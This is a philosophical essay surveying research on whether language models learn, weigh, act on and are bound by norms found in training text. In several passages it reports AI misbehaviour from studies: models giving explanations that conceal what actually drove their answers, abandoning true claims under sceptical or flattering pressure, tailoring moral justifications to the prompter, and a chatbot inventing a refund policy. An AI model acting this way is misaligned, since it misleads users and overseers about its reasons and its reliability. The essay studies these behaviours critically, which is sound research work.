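A defender of the corpus can reply that a language model doesn't need to pool the writers' answers. It learns to predict how a particular text continues, and it does this better if it can infer what sort of person is writing. Suppose a model trains on thousands of letters like these, in equal proportions. When asked the three questions separately, it should give "yes" a probability of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These probabilities are consistent because they describe a mixture of three kinds of writer. After "It was a promise, and such promises bind, so", the model should predict that the writer will condemn Sam, since only people like Ada write both premises. The contradiction arises only if someone takes the most likely answer to each question and attributes all three to one speaker.

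Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between speakers. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes work in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity and could detect what the model attributed to different characters in a story. Yu and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Simmons that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of whoever is prompting them. That is unwelcome in an adviser, but a model could hardly do it without having learned which reasons go with which speakers.

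The reply therefore seems right about what a model can learn, but it doesn't settle which speaker's score the model should use when a user asks whether Sam did wrong. If the model answers each such question as a different speaker would, the user still gets the majority's contradiction.

### Telling a defeater from a detail

In 2020, Rachel Rudinger and colleagues introduced a test in which a model classifies each new piece of information as strengthening or weakening an inference. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) gives the example of inferring from "A group of people perform on a stage" that they are performing for an audience. Learning that they are at a rehearsal weakens the inference. One part of the data, which *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario* (2021) calls δ-SOCIAL, concerns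 social norms.

The test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise irrelevant information, because every update either strengthens or weakens the conclusion. It also doesn't distinguish rebutting from undercutting.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues came closer to testing when a moral rule can be overridden in 2022 with MoralExceptQA, a set of cases in which people may think it acceptable to break a familiar rule, such as the rule against cutting in line. They prompted a model to consider questions such as what the rule is for and who would be worse off, and then to predict people's verdict. This method beat seven existing models by 6.2 percentage points on F1, a measure that reflects both false positives and false negatives. Scoring was still based on the verdict, so a model could be marked correct even if its reason was poor.

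*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to extract reason relations in Brandom's sense. A human expert states what he accepts and denies, and a language model proposes "tensions", which are parts of his position that it would be incoherent to hold together. The expert can reject a proposed tension. If he accepts it and revises his position, the software records an implication in Hlobil and Brandom's logic.

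Allen tried this on 350 words of a technical standard for recording where data come from, with one of the standard's editors as the expert. The model extracted ten commitments from the text and raised seven challenges. The dialogue ended with nine implications, and the expert retracted one claim. Six of the seven challenges matched problems documented in a published study of the standard's design. This suggests the model can find questions that a set of commitments leaves open, although it may have trained on the study.

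Allen also reports that a further premise can defeat the recorded implications, as living next door to Nora defeated Sam's excuse, but this follows automatically from how he constructs them. Apart from trivial cases, an implication holds only if the expert accepted exactly that combination of premises and conclusion, so any added premise defeats it. Sam's excuse, recorded this way, would fail if someone added that the ladder was blue. The system records an expert's reasons and who endorsed them, but doesn't distinguish a defeater from an irrelevant detail. Readers make that distinction constantly, and no list of accepted implications could cover every detail that doesn't matter.

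### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) grades models on how they reason about moral dilemmas, not on which side they take. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as deciding whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. Another language model checks which criteria the reasoning meets. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favour particular verdicts.

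On average, the reasoning of fourteen models satisfied 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice. It satisfied only 48 percent of those about logical process, which test whether the reasoning explains how competing considerations bear on each other. (The paper's text gives 41.5 percent, but the figures it lists for the models average 48.) In a scenario about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't make the connection that pupils who rely on a tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in tournaments.

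In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these scores underestimate the models. An answer can omit a consideration that the model can identify, so they gave models the philosophers' own task of writing criteria for each dilemma. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of what the human lists contained. Zhu and Lazar also found that many human criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After they had models rewrite 44 percent of the criteria in more general terms, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

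The lists are good evidence that models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that models can weigh them, since a list can include everything relevant without indicating which considerations override others. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81 percent of the human criteria but scored only 54 when it had to write an analysis. The higher scores after rewriting are also hard to interpret, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. Two small models both met 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria that earn credit.

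Models also did much of the rewriting and judging. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a bootstrapping problem because a model can judge whether another has noticed the morally relevant facts only if it is good at noticing them itself. The paper proposes changing irrelevant details of a scenario and checking whether a model still picks out the same moral features. This check needs no judge, but a model that always overlooked the letter-writer's wishes would pass it.

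High scores on such tests also do not show that the models got their reasons from pretraining text. Developers had post-trained the leading models, and people who rate answers may well prefer ones that mention many considerations.

### Reasons given and reasons at work

A model can state a good reason that had nothing to do with its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and a 2025 study that found similar gaps in the explanations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

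Kasat and colleagues tested whether models' choices in moral dilemmas match their stated reasons. They collected over 600 responses from thirteen models to six classic dilemmas, and had other models classify the reasoning by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. About 86 percent of the responses fell into the two highest stages, which appeal to abstract principles. Only about 20 percent of people reach those stages. The models' choices mostly matched their stated reasons, with an association of 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered typical of a lower stage.

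This last result is doubtful, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. Someone might refuse to steal a drug for his dying wife because he fears prison or because he thinks a fair legal order deserves respect, so we can't tell his stage from the refusal alone.

Changing the facts and seeing whether the answer changes is more informative. If a model objects to reading a letter because the writer chose his readers, it should drop the objection on learning that he has published the letter, but not on learning that the user is having a bad day. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. Any reasons those models gave were therefore not the only influence on their answers.

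People often rationalise too, and the recovery claim allows for that. A model that can apply the columnist's reason to e-mail and identify what would defeat it has learned that reason, even if something else produced the model's verdict. The gap between the stated reason and the actual cause of the verdict is a much bigger problem for the guidance claim, which requires the reason to affect what the model does.

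### Withdrawing the right claims

When challenged, a speaker should withdraw a claim only if the challenge is good and she can't answer it. In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) disputed chatbots' answers to a multiplication problem. Gemini conceded every time, even when he was clearly wrong, while GPT-4o offered to recompute.

Models can also be too slow to withdraw an answer. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested three small models on wrong answers that they could recognise as wrong when asked separately. The models retracted at most about a quarter of these answers, and one model retracted fewer than 2 percent on one test set. Sokol and colleagues cite a benchmark, Belief-R, on which even large models did little better than chance at revising their conclusions. The models sometimes gave up conclusions too readily and sometimes kept them despite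 good new evidence.

Sokol and colleagues tested eight models from October 2025 and their eight successors from February 2026, using a script of twenty challenges to claims such as "the Earth is round" and "2 + 2 = 4". The challenges offered no evidence against the claims. Some appealed to friendship, and others argued that a model can't know anything because its confidence only reflects its training data. Every model at some point endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgment. The newer models held out longer, and some rejected the appeals to friendship, but the sceptical arguments eventually worked on them too. The models could have admitted that they had no answer to the sceptic and still kept the claim, as most people would.

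The standard was strict, since a model failed if it gave way even once in five runs. The researchers didn't try the script on people, and they left out moral claims. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did include them in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, where they had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and questions about safety for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 percent.

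These figures don't by themselves show a fault, because the game requires players to change their minds after hearing a good argument. A comparison of persuasion techniques is more worrying. GPT-5 changed its position 72.7 percent of the time when the other model relied on information, and 64.4 percent of the time when it relied on the views of prominent people. One would expect a larger difference if GPT-5 had been responding mainly to the quality of the reasons. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 27.2 and 15.1 percent. Models also differ greatly in how readily they yield. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a set of debates about everyday quarrels in which Gemini changed 41.2 percent of its initial verdicts and its opponent changed 0.6 percent.

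In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) kept an explicit list of each debater's commitments. Thirteen students and nine systems built on three older language models took part in 192 debates about British politics. Crowd workers who read excerpts found all nine systems more persuasive than any of the students. When the researchers ranked the debaters by formal wins instead, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places.

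The ranking partly measures stubbornness, so it doesn't show that the students reasoned better. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own, and each model judged for itself whether it had done so. A debater who never gave way couldn't lose, however bad their arguments were.

Someone tracking a model's commitments may be unable to tell whether it has withdrawn one. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) treated a short answer by Claude about banning AI companions as a set of commitments, then stipulated a finding that contradicted one of the answer's premises. Claude remained coherent and could discuss how to revise its position, but it didn't clearly take the premise back.

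## Is a system that has learned norms from text bound by them?

Suppose Sam lets a software agent answer his messages, and the agent tells Nora, "The ladder will be back by Friday." On Sunday the ladder is still in Sam's garage. Nora can complain to Sam, because he chose to let the agent write for him. It is less clear that she could complain to the agent, or that an apology from it would mean anything.

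Being bound by a norm means being answerable for breaking it, so other people may fairly ask the offender to explain himself, put things right or accept a penalty. This differs from being guided by a norm. The law binds a thief even if it has no effect on what he does, whereas a guide dog is trained to stop at the kerb but has no duties as a pedestrian. Several philosophers think that language models are at best like the dog, guided by norms without being bound by them, while others give them a little more standing.

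### Conforming to a norm and taking part in it

*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) distinguishes conforming to a norm from taking part in it. A program that captions photographs conforms to the norm for "tiger" if it uses the word for the same pictures that people do. Someone who takes part in the norm can also appeal to it and argue about it. If she calls an animal a tiger and a friend says it is a leopard, she can point out that it has stripes, while leopards have spots. The friend can also question the norm itself by asking "Says who?"

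Schlangen argues that a program could be accurate enough never to need correcting only if there were a single correct set of norms, which a dataset could contain. But people disagree about which plants are weeds, and in 1893 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, and ruled that they were. Skill at matching labels is little help in disputes about what the labels should be, so even a very accurate program would need to be able to argue.

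Schlangen, writing about models like GPT-3, thinks a system would go some way towards meaningful language use if it kept a coherent set of norms, explained its own behaviour by them and responded to corrections. Current assistants routinely explain themselves and accept corrections, but they sometimes give up true claims and keep false ones, which casts doubt on how coherent their norms are. Schlangen also holds that whoever deploys a system must take on its commitments, because the system can't "suffer the consequences" of breaking them.

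Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends a paper that puts current models outside the practice of giving reasons altogether. The argument builds on Brandom's rejection of regularism, the view that norms are just regularities in behaviour. It goes roughly like this:

1. To assert something, a speaker has to undertake a commitment and be able to follow norms of inference.
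2. Producing the right sentences, however reliably, shows only that a system conforms to those norms.
3. Training gives a model statistical patterns about which words follow which, and these are a different kind of norm from norms of inference.
4. So a model only simulates assertion, even when it offers reasons, answers challenges and retracts claims.

The third step is the weakest. It describes how developers train a model, which doesn't settle what the model has learned. Base models do fairly well at telling a cleaner's reasonable demand for wages from her unreasonable demand for a new car, so they seem to have learned something about which reasons support which claims. The description also fits pretraining better than later stages, in which developers reward a model for solving a problem rather than for predicting likely words. The second step doesn't depend on any of this, because even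 if a model had learned every norm of inference, whether anyone could hold it to them would be a further question.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish participating in norms from being used within them. A taxi meter is a simple example of the second. Passengers and drivers apply norms about fares to its readings, and a reading can be wrong by those norms, but the meter isn't accountable for the error. Floridi and colleagues hold that if Alice asks a model for the capital of France and passes on the answer, she is responsible for the claim and the model isn't.

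Monti reaches a similar conclusion from Habermas, who held that people become responsible agents by growing up in a language community and learning to account for themselves to others. In *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024), he grants that language models are authors because they write original texts. But he regards their competence as derivative, because they have no lifeworld and learned from the writing of people who do. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) adds that a chatbot adapts to what its users write but does not reflect on its norms and change course as a result, as communicative action requires. He concludes that the people who develop, use and distribute these systems have to check the validity claims in the output and disclose that a machine wrote it.

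### Between a tool and a speaker

Floridi and colleagues report that Gubelmann, in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), holds that training on human feedback brings models into some of the norm-governed practices of language, so that their words have meaning through use, in Ludwig Wittgenstein's sense. He doesn't conclude that models are full speakers, and another of his 2024 papers is titled *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts Are beyond Them (For Now)*. One can hold that a model's sentences are correct or incorrect by the norms of English while denying that the model has promised or asserted anything.

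In *Sapience without sentience* (2026), Ryan Simonelli uses Brandom's distinction between sentience, the awareness that animals have, and sapience, the ability to grasp and use concepts. He argues that conceptual understanding is possible without sentience. If he is right, a lack of feeling doesn't by itself exclude a system from the practice of giving reasons. But one can understand a norm without being bound by it. A lawyer may understand a country's tax code, for example, but owe no tax there because she has never lived, worked or owned anything in that country.

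Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* gives the clearest account of a middle position. A norm-sensitive system tracks norms and adjusts when someone points out a violation. A norm-responsible agent also recognises the norms as binding on it and treats its statements as commitments. Suppose a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The model apologises and gives the right answer for the rest of the conversation, but in a new conversation it may say Sydney again. It has adjusted without committing itself to getting the answer right in future.

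Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some can look up earlier conversations. Leighton doesn't think either feature is enough to make a model norm-responsible. A model may reason its way to one side of a dilemma today and the other tomorrow without treating the conflict as something it has to resolve. To be norm-responsible, it would have to identify the earlier reasoning as its own, let that reasoning constrain what it does later, and defend, revise or retract it when the two conflict.

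An agent that keeps permanent notes could meet these three conditions, at least outwardly. Leighton replies that retrieving a statement isn't the same as owning it. He calls the gap conceptual and says better training won't close it, but he also limits his analysis to current architectures. These positions don't fit together well. Engineers may one day build a system that meets the conditions, if the conditions describe what a system does. If ownership is something beyond them, Leighton needs to explain what it is and how we know that other people have it.

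The philosopher Pete Wolfendale describes language models as "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it", and compares their output to rumour. If a rumour goes round a village that Sam is selling his house, people can understand it, draw conclusions from it and discover that it is false, even if no one stands behind it. The comparison suits a base model, whose text blends the writing of millions of people. It suits a company's chatbot less well, because a company makes a statement when it publishes a rumour on its own website.

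### Whether feedback in training is a sanction

Post-training often relies on people's ratings of a model's answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If rating answers is a way of holding a model to norms, then models trained this way have had something like a human upbringing.

Sambrotta denies that a system that has learned norms from text is bound by them. When an adult corrects a child, she treats the child as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it, whereas training only adjusts the model's statistics. Floridi and colleagues object that a model doesn't understand a reward as a reason and can't consider whether to accept it. Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) agree with Gubelmann to some extent. They count feedback as "social maintenance", their term for the reactions by which a community keeps a pattern of behaviour going.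 But they say training a model differs from training a dog to sit for a treat, because the dog already wanted the treat, while a model's developers supply the reward and also make it the only thing that matters during training. Once they deploy the model, the reward is gone, but the model keeps a learned tendency to act as if pleasing people mattered.

The objection that a model can't treat feedback as a reason is too broad, because it would also rule out much of the way people learn to talk. A one-year-old whose father says "No, that's a cat" can't consider whether to accept the correction either. Schlangen cites a 1986 study by Roberta Golinkoff in which about half of the attempts to communicate by children between twelve and eighteen months old led to some kind of repair.

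Human raters do apply norms when they give feedback. A rater who marks down an answer for inventing a court case is applying a norm about honesty, not one about which words usually occur together. But she is often just choosing the better of two answers, and she doesn't demand an explanation or expect anyone to make amends. A father who corrects his daughter does expect something of her, and within a few years she will be able to correct him too.

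How someone learned a norm doesn't settle whether it binds them. A man whose parents bribed him to tell the truth has the same duty to be honest as anyone else. It is more useful to ask what a system can do after training and how people are entitled to treat it.

### Who answers for a broken norm

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him. Floridi and colleagues use the case as an example of a model inventing facts, but it also supports their view that people and organisations are responsible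 for what a model writes.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that treating chatbots as proxies, who speak on someone else's behalf, doesn't always work. A promise or an order creates commitments between particular parties, and he argues that the proxy account leaves some of these commitments with no one to answer for them. He thinks we must then either deny that chatbots really speak or adopt a broader notion of responsibility that includes them. Sambrotta also rejects the proxy account, because in most conversations with a model nobody can identify the person it would be speaking for.

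Sam's agent has an obvious principal. But suppose Nora downloads a free model, runs it on her own laptop and asks how long a borrower may keep a ladder. If the answer is wrong, it is hard to say who misled her. Löhr's first option seems acceptable here. Nora has consulted a text that nobody asserted, like an unsigned note found in a library book, and she is responsible for how far she relies on it. The option is harder to accept when an agent arranges something with another person, because that person needs to know whether there is an agreement.

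Floridi and colleagues go further and claim that commitments and entitlements presuppose conscious agency. Companies are a problem for this claim, because a company can sign a contract, break it and pay damages, although few people think it has a mind. The people in a company do have minds, but the law holds the company itself to the contract, and usually not its individual shareholders. The law can do this because a company has assets, continues to exist when its staff change, and has officers who can answer for it.

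A language model has none of these. The same model may be running in thousands of conversations at once, and its developer may replace it next month. If Nora wanted to penalise the agent that wrote to her, it wouldn't be obvious what to penalise. Deleting Sam's copy would inconvenience Sam, and retraining the model would affect people who had nothing to do with the ladder. We currently can't hold models to account for these reasons, but they depend on how people build and own models, which could change.

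### Whether behaviour can settle it

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that no test of a model's behaviour could show that it has undertaken a commitment, because the criterion is "not behavioral but positional". On this view, being committed means having a place in a practice where people assess one another and participants can be challenged and sanctioned. In conversations between people and models, only the people decide whether an output is correct, only they are accountable, and an output has no standing until a person takes it up. Fenoglio thinks more capable models would not change this, but leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

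A driving licence works in much the same way. Someone who drives perfectly without one is still unlicensed. However, the authorities give licences to people who pass a driving test. Behaviour can't confer the status, but it is good evidence about who should have it, so Fenoglio's argument doesn't make behavioural tests pointless.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test for having a commitment that doesn't require looking for beliefs or intentions inside the system. It uses three ideas:

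- A constraint is any fact about a system that makes it harder for the system to perform well, such as a small memory or a misleading sentence in the prompt.
- A system is resource-rational if it does as well as possible given its constraints.
- A system has a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if it stays resource-rational when an experimenter changes its constraints. It has to find a new strategy when the old one stops being the best available.

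Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for having a normative commitment to the goal. Commitments can vary in strength: x has a stronger commitment than y if y fails under every constraint that makes x fail, and under at least one more. For example, a vegan who eats meat only when starving is more committed than one who also eats it to avoid offending a host. The test doesn't rank two vegans if one eats meat only when starving and the other only to avoid offending a host.

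By this standard, some language models have limited commitments. When a user replied "No, it's 7" after being told that 3 + 3 is 6, GPT-3 often agreed, but GPT-4 kept its answer. Fleig-Goldstein counts GPT-4's response as evidence of a genuine but limited commitment to rational norms. In his view, image generators fail when they are asked for a room without an elephant, draw one, apologise, and draw another. Newer models eventually abandoned simple truths under the scripted challenges, which would mark the limits of their commitments too.

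A good chess program may also pass this test. It searches fewer moves ahead when it has less time, and it uses extra memory when it has more. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system with this capacity to pursue a win at chess is committed to winning, but nobody could fairly reproach the program for losing. The test seems to measure how robustly a system pursues a goal, which is valuable to know about an agent with access to someone's mail, but it doesn't show that the agent owes anyone anything. Fleig-Goldstein partly allows for this, because he thinks people must also decide which failures in AI systems to excuse, which to forgive, and which show that a system isn't competent to bear responsibility.

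Anagnou and Salge apply a behavioural definition to groups instead of individuals. They want to avoid assuming that artificial norms must rest on human psychology, and they count a pattern as a norm if it passes three tests:

1. Members of the group come to behave more alike.
2. The pattern depends on members' rewarding or punishing one another, now or at some earlier time in the same community. Experimenters can test this by removing the means of doing so.
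3. Similar groups can settle on different patterns, as countries do when they choose a side of the road to drive on.

Anagnou and Salge apply the definition to an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in which 24 agents built on language models repeatedly met in pairs and each chose a name from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each group came to share one name, and different groups settled on different names. Anagnou and Salge conclude that using the shared name was a norm. Fenoglio discusses the same experiment and denies that it was a norm, because he thinks the pattern counts as one only if people at some stage treat it as one.

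They mean different things by "norm". The agents kept the pattern going by making each other lose points, as Anagnou and Salge's second test requires. But the group had no rule in Hart's sense, because no agent criticised another for choosing the wrong name. The experiment shows that models can sustain a convention when someone gives them points to play for, but it doesn't show whether they can be answerable to one another.

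The third test is also too strict. It rightly excludes trading firms' race for the fastest connection, which always ends at whatever speed technology allows. But if every community under similar conditions banned killing one's neighbours, the test might exclude that ban too, even though it is as clear a norm as any.

Anagnou and Salge's other case is more directly about what models inherit from text. In 2025, Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues gave models questions the models could answer correctly, but added unanimous wrong answers from other "participants" to the prompt. The models often switched to the majority's answer, even though the participants were only lines of text and couldn't reward or punish them. Training models to follow instructions reduced this effect, which suggests it came from pretraining. Anagnou and Salge call such behaviour an emulated regularity. Human communities maintained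 the behaviour through praise and disapproval and wrote about it, and the model reproduces it without belonging to any community that enforces it.

### The law library

A law library isn't bound by the laws in its books, and owning a book on contracts doesn't make it liable for breach of contract. Lawyers still rely on it to find out what the law is. Leighton makes the related point that people can check maps and inscriptions for accuracy, draw inferences from them and use them to coordinate, even though a map isn't a speaker.

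Most of what people claim about norms in text could therefore be true even if no model is bound by anything. The columnist meant what she wrote about letters, so the claim that text expresses norms still holds. A model could identify her norm and her reason for it without being bound by the norm, as a historian might. Whether her norm deserves to be followed doesn't depend on whether the system that found it is a responsible agent, because an argument is equally good whoever or whatever repeats it.

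A guide dog is a better comparison for the guidance claim than a library, because a library doesn't do anything. The dog's training reliably makes it stop at kerbs, so its owner can cross the road safely even though the dog has no duty to stop. Similarly, an agent could open the flight confirmation and leave the rest of the mail alone because it had learned the columnist's norm, without owing this to the people who wrote the letters. Someone who follows Sambrotta may refuse to call this following a norm, but the letters would still remain private.

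Some stronger versions of the thesis do depend on participation. According to one, a model joins our linguistic community by learning to talk from our texts, and so takes on the commitments its sentences express. If the critics are right, Nora can rely on the agent's promise only as a prediction, or as a promise by Sam.

Another version of the argument applies to models Habermas's claim that speakers who argue against the norms of fair discussion contradict themselves. But if a model isn't a speaker, it doesn't contradict itself by writing a persuasive case for excluding half a village from a meeting, just as a printing press wouldn't by printing one. Developers who want a model to respect those norms have to train it to do so, because they can't infer that it is bound by them from the fact that it produces arguments.

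Participation also matters because accountability helps keep people honest. Sam has a reason to return Nora's ladder even when he doesn't feel like it, since he will have to face her. If a model can't be held to account, nothing comparable reinforces the norms it learned from text. The people who deploy it are accountable, however, so they have a reason to check whether it acts on the norms it can recite.

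## Why should a norm found in text be followed?

A model could learn from an advice column that people shouldn't read each other's letters, and from a household manual that a husband may open his wife's letters but she may not open his. Most people today would say that only the column's rule is worth following. Their reason can't be that the rule appears in a text, because the manual's rule does too.

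### The missing premise

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals would reason for a while about what is the case and then start telling readers what ought to be the case. He thought they owed an explanation of how the one followed from the other. Someone who takes norms from text can make the same jump:

1. The writers in this corpus treat reading other people's letters as wrong.
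2. So reading other people's letters is wrong.

The first statement could be true and the second false. The argument needs a bridging premise, such as "Whatever the writers in this corpus treat as wrong is wrong." That premise makes the argument valid, but it equally supports every other rule the writers agreed on. It would support the manual's rules too if the writers had all been husbands who agreed with its author. A weaker, more plausible premise is that the writers' opinion gives us some reason to think the act is wrong, but we then need to know what kind of reason it is and when it fails.

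Real corpora also contain disagreement about norms. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that such disagreement should leave us unsure what is right, and even whether there is a single right answer. Anyone who picks norms for an AI system must therefore fill a "justificatory gap". The difficulty extends beyond moral norms, because the system also needs a way to decide what to do overall when morality, law and custom conflict.

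### Does a description stay a description?

The dispute over Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgments from crowd workers, was largely about whether a norm found in text should be followed. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object that Delphi judged short snippets with almost no context. They cite evidence that people resolve moral dilemmas differently when acting them out in virtual reality than when reading about them. Delphi also mixed different kinds of norm. It answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you're Mormon and to drinking coffee if you're pregnant, although the first is a religious rule and the second is health advice.

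Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging people's moral judgments. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on those people's judgments could learn to treat the prejudice as moral. The researchers call this "the tyranny of the mean".

Delphi's developers answer that they were only describing what people think. In *Can machines learn morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) write that prescriptive conclusions would need further arguments, which they don't try to give. They also acknowledge that a model like theirs can pick up prejudices that crowd workers share. Talat and colleagues reply that a model which outputs moral judgments is prescriptive whatever its makers intended.

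That reply is too strong. An atheist can report that Episcopalians require men to take off their hats in church without requiring it himself, and Delphi could have printed that most crowd workers would call an act wrong. Instead it printed "It's wrong", which a user could take as either a report of the workers' views or a verdict on the act.

The developers' answer fails once a system acts on the output. Jiang and colleagues mention that other researchers have used Delphi to steer software agents in text-based games towards social norms, and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Suppose a company uses a similar model to block messages. It couldn't justify blocking a customer's message by saying that the label "wrong" was purely descriptive, because it treated the label as a reason to block the message. The company may have a good reason for doing so, perhaps that it wants to avoid offending most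 of its customers, but that reason is a bridging premise that the company has to defend.

### Norms that exist because people hold them

English speakers answer the phone with "hello", though any other word would do. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in defining a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent.

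They turn this into a formal test by imagining that someone's memories are edited so that people in them said "duck duck duck" wherever they had said "hello". If the person's greeting follows a convention, "duck duck duck" should become more likely than "hello" after a complete edit, and its probability should rise with the share of memories edited. On their account, a convention of approving or disapproving of some behaviour creates a norm if it extends across much of a society.

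Text can reasonably be treated as an authority on conventions such as greetings, forms of address, table manners and the layout of a business letter. If people in some place say "hello", anyone who wants to be understood there has a reason to say it too, and there is no deeper fact about which word is correct. A model trained on the writing of a society that said "duck duck duck" instead would be right to learn that. Getting from what people do to what a model should do requires only the premise that one should follow harmless conventions when dealing with people who rely on them.

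Convention often supplies only part of a norm. Leibo and colleagues point out that it is arbitrary which string of sounds is a slur, but that this doesn't make using one any less serious. A model can learn from a corpus which words are slurs, but the reason not to use them is that they degrade people, which isn't a convention about words.

Conventions can also conflict. Leibo and colleagues describe a road where the sign says 65 miles per hour but drivers expect each other to do 75. A driver might still not know which norm to obey, even if a corpus documented both perfectly.

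The more serious problem is that people held the manual's rule too. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that "appropriate" doesn't always mean "morally good", and they mention slavery as a social order whose practices people once considered appropriate. Respecting only harmless conventions would require a judgment about harm that can't come from the convention itself, since the manual's author presumably saw no harm in his rule.

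*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. According to the paper, developers already do this to some extent. Annotators who compare two answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, so they apply a standard for assistants instead of just saying which answer they would enjoy. The paper holds that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and may refuse to harm others.

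Centuries of writing about secretaries, librarians and lawyers could help fill in these standards. If a user asks an agent to find a flight confirmation, its role as an assistant gives it a reason to leave the rest of the inbox alone. But a role can be unjust. The manual's rule, for example, is a role norm for wives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate the standards for its role. That seems right, but then a role norm gets its authority from the agreement and not from tradition. Convention can therefore justify etiquette, the meanings of words, and the details of roles that are acceptable on other grounds.

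### Writers as witnesses

Saying "duck duck duck" on the phone is wrong only by convention, but people think cruelty is wrong regardless of convention. For norms like the one against cruelty, a defender of the corpus could say that the writers recognized the act was wrong rather than making it wrong. Their agreement would then be evidence that it is wrong, like the agreement of many witnesses.

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out how strong such evidence can be in 1785. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and each of 101 judges independently gets it right with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is

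P = Σ C(101, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. If p is 0.6, P is about 0.98. Three such judges would manage only 0.65, so the number of judges makes a big difference. But if p is 0.4, the majority of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time. When people are more likely than not to be wrong, adding more of them makes things worse.

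The theorem also assumes that the judges don't influence each other and don't share sources of error. In the following cases, each of the 101 writers is still right 60 percent of the time overall:

| How the writers reach their views | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 98% |
| They form five groups of about twenty, and everyone in a group copies one independent judge | 68% |
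| Each has a 30% chance of copying the same columnist, who is right 60% of the time, and otherwise judges independently | 62% |
| They share a prejudice that affects a quarter of the questions | 75% |

The second row is in effect a vote among five people. In the third row, most writers think for themselves, but this hardly helps. When the columnist is wrong, each writer is right only if he doesn't copy her and judges correctly, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the majority is nearly always wrong too. Adding more writers would push the figure down towards 60 percent, the reliability of the columnist alone.

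The last row assumes that each writer is right only 40 percent of the time on questions affected by the prejudice and two times in three on the others. The majority is then wrong about 98 percent of the affected questions and right about nearly all the others. This is probably the closest to a real corpus. The majority would look equally large on theft and on the rights of wives, but it would be excellent evidence about the first and very poor evidence about the second.

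Copying is very common in text. Newspapers reprint columns, people quote each other, and websites duplicate whole pages. Synthetic training data adds more statements of a norm, but not necessarily more independent judgments about it.

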